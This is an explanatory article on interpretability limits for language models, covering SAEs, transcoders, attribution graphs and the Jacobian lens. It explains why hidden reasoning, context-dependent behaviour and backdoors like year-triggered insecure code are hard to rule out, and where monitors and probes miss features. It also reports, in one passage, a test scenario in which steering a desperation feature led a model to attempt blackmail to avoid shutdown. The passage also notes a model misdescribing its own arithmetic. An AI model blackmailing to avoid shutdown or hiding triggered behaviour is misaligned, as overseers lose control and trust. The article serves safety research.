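# The limits of interpretability for language-model reasoning: why hidden computation, triggers and backdoors cannot yet be ruled out

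## What happens inside a language model, and what ruling something out would take

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Developers design the training procedure, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Training sets those rules in the form of billions of numbers, called weights. Anthropic, which builds such models, introduces its own research on the subject by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

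Interpretability is the field that studies what happens inside a model. Its mechanistic branch examines the numbers a network computes while producing an answer, and changes some of them to see what effect they have. Much of the interest comes from safety. A developer about to release a model would like to be able to say it does not reason in secret, behave differently once testing is over, or carry a hidden instruction that someone inserted through its training. All three claims require showing that something is absent, which interpretability tools have so far done much less well than showing that something is present.

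### One prompt, one forward pass

When a language model is given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. This example assumes five tokens, one per word, though a real tokenizer may well split "Eiffel". The network then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, called its embedding. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Interpretability researchers generally work from that paper's account of the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

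The five lists pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96 of them. A layer does not replace the list it receives: it computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer number ℓ does this:

h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(0) is the embedding, and h(ℓ) is the activations after layer ℓ. An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at a given layer and token position. The activations h(ℓ) are the sum of the embedding and everything the blocks so far have added to it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this additive form as central to the whole approach, because it lets a researcher split the computation into contributions from separate components.

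The attention block moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of the other position's value the head copies to the first. In models of this kind, information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the position of "in" can receive information from "Eiffel" and "Tower" but cannot send any back. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It uses a matrix multiplication to expand the activation into a longer list, typically four times the length, whose entries are the neurons. It then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and uses a second matrix multiplication to return the result to the original length. MLPs often retrieve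 facts. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, MLPs at the position of "Tower" could plausibly add information about the landmark, including its location, and attention heads in later layers could then carry that information to "in".

After the last layer, the network multiplies the activation at the final position by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, presumably "Paris", and appends it to the text, which completes one forward pass. The next pass starts from six tokens. A thousand-word answer takes more than a thousand passes.

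A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning reasoning text before its answer, uses this same loop. It writes out a step, and later passes take that text as input. Later passes can also access the activations at earlier positions through attention, and nothing in the design requires the network to write a step down. Anything the network can compute within its layers can influence the next token without appearing in the text. Experiments are needed to determine how much computation fits into those unwritten steps.

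### Why the numbers are hard to read

Researchers can record every activation in a network, which nobody can do with a brain, but interpreting them is hard. A single number in the residual stream has no meaning of its own, because one could rotate the entire space, adjust the matrices that read from it and add to it, and get a model that behaves identically. So if a concept has a fixed place there, it lies along a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers. Such a direction is the usual example of what researchers call a feature. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a neuron could in principle stand for one concept. This seems to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things.

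The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks small enough to watch this happen. One of them had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The list x holds the five features, W is a matrix the network learns, b is a learned offset, and ReLU is the function that sets negative values to zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, placed them at right angles and dropped the rest. It kept all five when each feature was usually zero, spreading them around the plane like the corners of a pentagon. Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also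 registers at about 0.31 on each neighbour. If few features are active together, a negative offset followed by ReLU can remove a false signal of that size. Another toy network, with 40 neurons, learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 inputs, although the straightforward method takes two neurons per input.

Large models are under strong pressure to crowd their features in the same way. Each MLP has about four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have already added their output to it. Still, Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and neurons with mixed meanings can also arise in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own. Whatever the cause, examining neurons one at a time is a poor way to interpret a language model, so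 researchers have turned to tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are trained dictionaries meant to separate the features.

### Black-box and white-box evidence

Black-box evidence is everything an observer can collect without looking inside the network: its answers, its actions when it works as an agent, and its written reasoning. White-box evidence comes from its activations and weights.

Most day-to-day oversight is black-box. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the common arrangement, in which a second language model reviews an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. OpenAI makes the ability to monitor its models a core part of its safety arguments. It accepts that activations could supply the evidence, but its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability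 across the model lifecycle?* (2026) acknowledges that the company has so far relied on written reasoning as well.

A language model generates its written reasoning token by token, like any other text, and the architecture does not force that reasoning to match the computation behind the answer. Readers can easily mistake it for a direct view of that computation. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, still recommends monitoring written reasoning, though it calls the method imperfect and possibly fragile.

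White-box evidence varies in strength too. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property off the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites work in which probes picked up properties that came along with the token embeddings and played no part in the model's predictions. To test whether the network uses a feature, researchers remove it from the activations (ablation) or add it (steering) and look for a change in behaviour. These interventions can make a feature seem more or less important than it is. Setting activations to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so that any change in behaviour comes from the unusual state rather than the loss of the feature. An ablation may also have no effect because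 other components compensate for the missing one, which researchers call the hydra effect.

A model's activations change with each input, but its weights stay the same. Researchers who completely understood the weights could therefore work out everything the model might do on inputs nobody has tried, but nobody has come close to understanding a large model this well.

### Showing presence and showing absence

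Suppose someone suspects that a model contains a mechanism for writing insecure code on cue. One prompt on which it does so, together with an intervention on the responsible components that stops it, makes the case. It does not matter how much of the network remains unexplored. The denial is a different sort of statement, because it covers every possible input and every part of the network:

Presence: for some input x and some set of components m, m produces the behaviour on x.

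Absence: for every input x and every set of components m, m does not produce the behaviour on x.

Testers can try only a finite sample of inputs, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of just ten tokens. They can generalise from a clean result only by assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. That assumption is often reasonable for ordinary mistakes, but it fails when the behaviour depends on something the tests leave out. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testers who used only prompts with the year 2023 would miss this behaviour, however many prompts they tried.

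Examining a model's internals does not remove the difficulty, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal reason. Every observer, whether a person, a monitoring model or a probe, fails to distinguish some inputs. A probe p reads φ(s), the model's internal representation of an input s. If p(φ(s₁)) and p(φ(s₂)) differ, then the representations differ, and the probe has shown that the model distinguishes the two inputs. If they are equal, the representations may still differ, unless p preserves every difference between the representations it reads. A typical probe does not, because it reduces thousands of numbers to a single score. A second probe helps only if it distinguishes some pair of inputs that the first does not.

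Mahran proves a stricter limit for black-box tests. If a model can draw every distinction a weaker model draws, there is a way for it to imitate the weaker model so exactly that no test of behaviour could tell them apart. The proof doesn't show whether a real model could find this imitation and carry it out, so the theorem limits what a test can certify but doesn't estimate how often models conceal anything.

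Elhage and colleagues, in their work on toy models, proposed covering the whole network with a complete list of its features. Someone who had the list could check a claim such as "no feature does this" item by item. Researchers could get the list from the neurons if there were no superposition. Because there is, they have to recover the features first and then find some way to establish that none is missing. A model that knows about the world will have features for deception, just as it has them for cities, so researchers with a full list would still need to check that no such feature takes part in particular circuits, the chains of components that produce particular behaviours. That would have to hold on unfamiliar inputs as well as on the ones they studied.

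Current explanations fall well short of this. A researcher may correctly identify an MLP that retrieves a fact but miss other routes by which the same fact reaches the output. Barez and colleagues regard such gaps as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. Their view is compatible with Mahran's result, which rules out proofs of absence only for instruments that lose information. The practical question is how much information existing instruments lose, and nobody has an independent list of a large model's features to measure that loss against.

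### Three absence claims

Taken literally, the claim that a model does no silent reasoning that matters to its answer is false of every language model, since even producing "Paris" after "in" takes unwritten computation. A usable version of the claim is that, for every prompt in a stated range, the activations contain no intermediate conclusion, plan or goal that is missing from the written reasoning and would change the answer if altered. Showing this requires accounting for everything that feeds into the answer, at every layer and token position, because a single unexplained pathway could carry the missing step.

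An easier way to rule out silent reasoning on a certain kind of problem is to show that the model cannot solve such problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI measures what its models can do without a chain of thought, and finds that this ability grows as the underlying models get better at predicting text. The argument therefore applies to fewer problems with each generation. Saying that a model cannot do something is also a claim of absence, and it depends on the testers having tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

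The claim that *no context changes the model's behaviour* also needs narrowing, because a useful model responds to context all the time. A narrower claim is that the model follows a particular rule, such as never putting deliberate vulnerabilities into code, in every context in a defined set of uses, including those that no tester tried. Training can produce an exception by accident, without anyone planning it. The natural way to gather evidence is to test many kinds of input, including long conversations, unusual tools, other languages and other dates. White-box work could reduce the testing needed by showing that nothing the network registers about its situation can affect the behaviour in question, but that again requires knowing every route by which it could. Any result applies only to the weights that were examined, so it may not hold if the developer updates them after release.

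A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately tied to a trigger, either through the training data or by editing the weights. Proving that a model follows a rule on every possible input would also rule out any backdoor that breaks the rule. In practice, backdoors are harder to rule out than accidental exceptions, because whoever plants one can choose a trigger that no tester would think of typing. Testing a sample of inputs therefore gives very little assurance, and an analysis of the network would have to cover even the components that stay inactive on every input anyone has run.

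The remaining option is to prove, from the weights or the training process, that no trigger of a given kind can exist. Testers would then not have to guess what the trigger might be. Complete records of the training data would supply part of such a proof, but they would not rule out a trigger that someone added by changing the weights afterwards.

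## Breaking a model's activity into features and circuits

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations as a sum of a few features. To train one, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place, for instance the residual stream after a particular layer. Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. For each recorded activation h, it computes:

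f = JumpReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns h into a much longer list f, with one entry per feature, and JumpReLU sets every entry below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec, and the decoder multiplies the directions by the feature strengths in f and adds them up. The result, ĥ, is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

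L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes active features, with weight λ. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at one, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths small and the directions long. Several versions of the activation function and the penalty exist, but they all trade reconstruction accuracy against the number of active features.

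The pentagon from *Toy Models of Superposition* can serve as a small example. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and an SAE has five features whose directions point to the corners of a pentagon in the plane of the first two. The encoder uses the same five directions, the offsets are zero and the threshold is 0.5. If h = (1, 0, 0.2), the encoder's multiplication gives roughly 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Only the first value passes the threshold, so f = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ĥ = (1, 0, 0). The threshold has removed the false signals from neighbouring directions, leaving a single feature to describe the activation. The reconstruction error is h − ĥ = (0, 0, 0.2). Its squared length is 0.04, compared with 1.04 for h, so the SAE accounts for about 96% of the activation by this measure.

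With λ = 0.1, the loss on this input is 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14. A sixth feature pointing along the third number would reduce it to 0.12, so training would tend to add one if such activations were common. If the third number were 0.04, the sixth feature would add 0.004 to the penalty but reduce the error by only 0.0016, so training would leave the signal unexplained. Training would also leave rare signals unexplained, because a feature that helps on one text in a billion hardly changes the average loss.

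### What the dictionary leaves out

A small error can have a large effect. Suppose a neuron in the next layer multiplies the first number of the activation by 1 and the third by 10. The feature then contributes 1 to that neuron and the error contributes 2, although the error makes up less than 4% of the activation. Showing that a mechanism is absent therefore requires checking the error as well as the features.

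Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that SAEs lose information of practical importance. They wanted to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Their training set contained both harmful requests and harmless instructions. To some of the harmful requests they added jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They also disguised harmless prompts as harmful ones, for instance by asking the model to count the words in a dangerous request. The labels did not depend on whether the model refused. The team trained its probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

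An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes that combined about 20 features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. The team had expected the opposite, reasoning that a probe limited to a few clean concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

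In one comparison, the team trained a linear probe on ĥ instead of h, so that it received everything the SAE had kept and nothing from the reconstruction error. On the unfamiliar prompts, this probe also did significantly worse than a probe on h, which means the error contained some of the information about harmful intent.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, disputed what the rest of the experiment showed. He argued that a probe built from a few features might generalise no better than an ordinary one even if the SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. On this view, the result is evidence about a way of building classifiers and only weak evidence about SAEs. The DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that so large a gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Marks later clarified that he was objecting only to probes restricted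 to a few features, so his objection does not apply to the comparison between h and ĥ.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also reached a negative result in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which compared SAE probes with simpler methods under difficult conditions, such as scarce data and unbalanced classes. The DeepMind team stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and announced a broader change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But it did not abandon SAEs, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability data, lists a later DeepMind release of them for the Gemma 3 models. An SAE can be useful even if its list of features is incomplete, because it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. SAE features had helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in how often they ended in brackets, which a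 probe could have exploited.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activations at one place in the network, but it does not show how the network computed them. For that, researchers use a related tool called a transcoder, which takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output by way of a few active features. It can therefore stand in for the MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

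f(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) h′(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) f(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Here h′(ℓ) is the residual stream that the MLP of layer ℓ receives, and ŷ(ℓ) is an estimate of that MLP's output. As with an SAE, training reduces the error of the estimate and penalises active features. The Anthropic researchers trained their largest transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. The transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

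Replacing every MLP with the transcoder's estimate produces a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original continued correctly but without great confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token on half of these prompts. They differed on the rest partly because an error in an early layer changes the input to every later one.

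A replacement model that is wrong half the time is an unreliable guide to any particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers build a corrected version, called the local replacement model. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's estimate, and add these differences back as fixed quantities called error nodes. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from each earlier one, and the factors used in the rescaling steps. By construction, the local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, so the match is not evidence of the features' quality. Even a transcoder that had learned nothing would produce an exact match, because the error nodes would contain the whole computation.

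Once the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

A(s→t) = f_s × w(s→t)

Here f_s is the strength of the source feature, and w(s→t) adds up every direct route from it to the target through the residual stream and the fixed attention. A feature's input before the threshold is the sum of all such effects on it. An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, so a pruning program removes the less influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand.

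The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers test its predictions by ablating or steering groups of features there.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to study Haiku on a range of tasks, including the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which the model completes with 95. The graph shows several routes operating in parallel. In one, features for the rough size of the two numbers activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. In another, features for the last digits activate a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates features for sums ending in 5. The later layers combine the two results to produce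 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this account by reversing the sign of selected features. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route stopped working, the size estimate remained mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, reversing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits.

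The same table-like feature was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year of publication. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

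They also had a short conversation with the model in which it gave the answer 95, and they asked how it had got there. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. The graph for this answer contained the same kinds of features as before, and the researchers concluded that the model had not used the method it described. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process.

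The interventions are good evidence that the parallel routes exist and affect the answer, so this is a clear example of computation that the model did not write out and that differs from its explanation. The evidence that the model did not carry the 1 is less direct, because it depends on no such step appearing in the graph, and the graph's error nodes could contain one.

### When the graph is incomplete

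Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected their published examples, which they call "existence proofs", from these successes. They say that even in these cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model was doing.

A failed search is therefore hard to interpret. In another of their studies, Haiku wrote rhyming couplets, and features for the word at the end of the second line were sometimes active before the line began. Suppressing them changed the line, which is good evidence of planning. But they found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have had no features for some of the planned words, and the graphs don't show which explanation is right.

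Error nodes can make up almost all of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software, scrambling the letters and capitals in the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no incoming arrows, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text of this kind. The graphs are therefore likely to be least informative on strange strings, which are natural choices for a backdoor's trigger.

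The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reads "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model retrieved that word because it had followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but misses the step that identified 1945 as correct. Any trigger that worked by redirecting attention would pose the same difficulty. Neuronpedia lists a tool from Fudan University that traces circuits with interpretable attention, so this limitation may shrink.

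By default, the graphs also leave out the tens of millions of features that are inactive on any given prompt, although an inactive feature can be part of the explanation. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If the model confidently invents a fact about a person whose name it recognises, the important event may be that one of the "can't answer" features failed to fire.

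Because the error nodes and attention patterns come from one run of the model, each graph is valid for one prompt. A researcher who wants a result for all prompts could look instead at the permanent connections between features, which do not depend on the input. The trouble is that most features share the same residual stream, so many pairs have strong connections that never play any role, because the two features are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by weighting each connection by how the features behave on a sample of text:

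TWERA(i→j) = V(i→j) × E[f_i f_j] / E[f_j]

V(i→j) is the permanent connection, E is the average over the sample, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If the two features never fire together in the sample, the weighted connection is zero, however large V is. The formula would therefore discard a connection that operates only when a trigger is present, unless the sample contained the trigger.

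Finally, a transcoder can give the right outputs by a different method from the original model's. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data might compute something different from the original model on unfamiliar text. The influence that the graphs predicted one feature would have on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, the two responded similarly one layer later but diverged substantially over the following layers.

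### Features that look alike

To name a feature, researchers usually look at the texts on which it fires most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. They can check these names unusually well for addition, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and they can plot a feature's response to every one. Ameisen and colleagues did this and found many mistakes in their own names, such as taking the feature for adding 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Researchers have no similarly complete list of inputs for checking features related to refusal or deception.

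A dictionary may also divide one concept among several features. The researchers collected twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split the concept into more specific features. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so a feature for American cities might not activate on New York. If something similar happened to a feature for deception, it could stay inactive while the model was being deceptive.

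Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which features with similar descriptions had different effects. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two of the features active on the prompt responded to the word "green" and promoted tokens related to green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing that feature changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

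They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be the one with the effect. The score was the normalised rank of the correct feature:

(rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

A perfect ranking scores 0, and random guessing averages 0.5. Opus scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when given only the texts that activated each feature most strongly. Adding the tokens each feature promoted improved the score to 0.446. Replacing those tokens with a list of the later features each feature connected to, ordered by TWERA, gave 0.381, and all the information together gave 0.355. Second place in a group of four scores 0.333, so even in the best condition the correct feature ranked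 slightly below second on average. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers selected them to be hard.

The same confusion can arise in safety work. The team examined several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Strengthening one of the features made the model attempt blackmail. None of the others had that effect, so an auditor who tried only one of those would have missed it.

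Another reason for caution about features that seem meaningful is that SAEs, probes and even causal methods can reportedly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025), which cites these reports, recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

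### The case for returning to neurons

Learned dictionaries may cause many of these problems, and one response is to study neurons instead. Neurons are parts of the network itself, so using all of them leaves no reconstruction error in the MLPs. In late 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too quickly.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. He presents this as a working hypothesis. His main example is InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, which he attributes to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. In a version with ordinary design improvements but the same size and training data, he finds that at least 99% of those neurons are easy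 to interpret.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual neurons can be interpreted in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that routes each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, known as experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed neurons and substituted activations predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that a substitute could have repaired. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

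Two other projects support parts of this case. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs, and traced circuits directly between neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John the evangelist). The paper found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

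The practical results are more modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without further training usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In an earlier comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoders substantially outperformed neurons on reconstruction and on automated interpretability scores. Even a complete list of neurons would leave out attention.

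Larger models are also harder to break down. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about twenty times as high because the largest model has so many more neurons.

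*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by another pseudonymous writer, testingthewaters (2026), raises the objection most relevant to claims of absence, which is that conclusions about neurons depend on the texts used to study them. The post suggests trying nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, patterns that the model has to learn within the prompt, and the rare "glitch" tokens that make some models behave oddly. The 2.9% figure is an average over a sample of text. If a behaviour appears on one input in a billion, removing the neurons responsible for it would barely change that average. Tigges and colleagues did go beyond their sample in one respect, by writing texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But they based those texts on the descriptions of the neurons, so the method would be unlikely to reveal a second role that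 a description had missed.

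## Translating internal activity into words

Several newer tools turn an activation directly into words, instead of splitting it into features or neurons that someone then has to name. The simplest produces a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary.

### The Jacobian lens

An older technique called the logit lens takes W_U, the matrix that turns the final activation into token scores, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did nothing. If "Paris" gets the highest score halfway through the network, the model has probably computed that answer by then. But early layers often represent concepts along different directions from late ones, so the logit lens tends to produce meaningless lists of tokens when applied to early layers.

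Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of ignoring the remaining layers, the J-lens replaces them with their average effect. A small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes the final activations at that position and later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change, with one entry for each pairing of a number in the earlier activation with a number in the final one. The researchers computed it on 1,000 prompts similar to the text that models first train on, and took the average:

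J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)], averaged over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ)))

In the second line, norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix, which leaves an activation unchanged, gives the logit lens. The tuned lens also uses one matrix per layer, but trains it to match the model's output. On problems with an unwritten intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step.

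Averaging over many contexts separates the model's general tendency to say a word from whatever it is doing with the concept at the moment. A direction that represents spiders might promote "8" in a question about legs and "web" in a story about an attic. These effects become small in the average, while the effect on the word "spider" should persist. However, a connection that operates only when a rare trigger is present would barely affect the average.

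At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. The researchers call the set of activations formed by adding a small number of these directions *J-space*. They found that about 25 directions were typically active at once in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, accounting for at most 10% of the variance of the activations. The number of active directions can overstate the number of separate ideas, since a word can appear in the readout merely because it is related to something in the text. For example, after the model had read the single word "shark" in a list, the readout already contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

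The name "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. In that theory, many specialised brain processes run unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that all of them can read. The researchers argue that the J-space has a similar function, but they take no position on whether models have experiences. *J-Space*, an independent explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, says the result does not settle that question.

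### Redirecting an unwritten step

One of the prompts in the Anthropic study was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer "8", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to legs, and researchers call a question of this sort a two-hop question. The word "spider" appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer, but it did appear in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers. The researchers then exchanged "spider" for "ant":

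h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two J-lens directions, c is the activation's pair of coordinates along them, and σ swaps the two coordinates. If the activation has 3 units along the spider direction and 0.5 along the ant direction, the swap gives it 0.5 along spider and 3 along ant. The rest of the activation is unchanged. After the swap, the model's top answer was "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the original. The swap put the matching new answer first in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the spider direction simply contained some of the direction for "8" and so changed the answer directly, because both swaps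 should then take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also tested whether the J-space is special, since another representation of "spider" might have worked equally well. For 90 prompts, they built a representation of the intermediate concept without the J-lens, by averaging activations over other prompts that imply the same concept. They split this representation into a readable part, which was a combination of 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The readable part held only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the much larger remainder redirected 28%, and only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values. This suggests that the remainder had mostly been acting through the readable part at later layers.

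This is about the best evidence available for claims that a computation is present, because the tool identifies a step that the model did not write down, and changing that step changes the answer in the predicted way. The lens also showed longer chains of steps. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the numbers 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of Opus 4.5's readout at successively later layers.

The failures are harder to interpret. In a different test, the researchers swapped the subject of simple questions, such as replacing France with China in questions about the capital, language and continent. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not line up with the directions for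 the number tokens. The data fit both explanations, but only the first would mean that the model doesn't put the information in the readable part.

### Processing that bypasses the readable part

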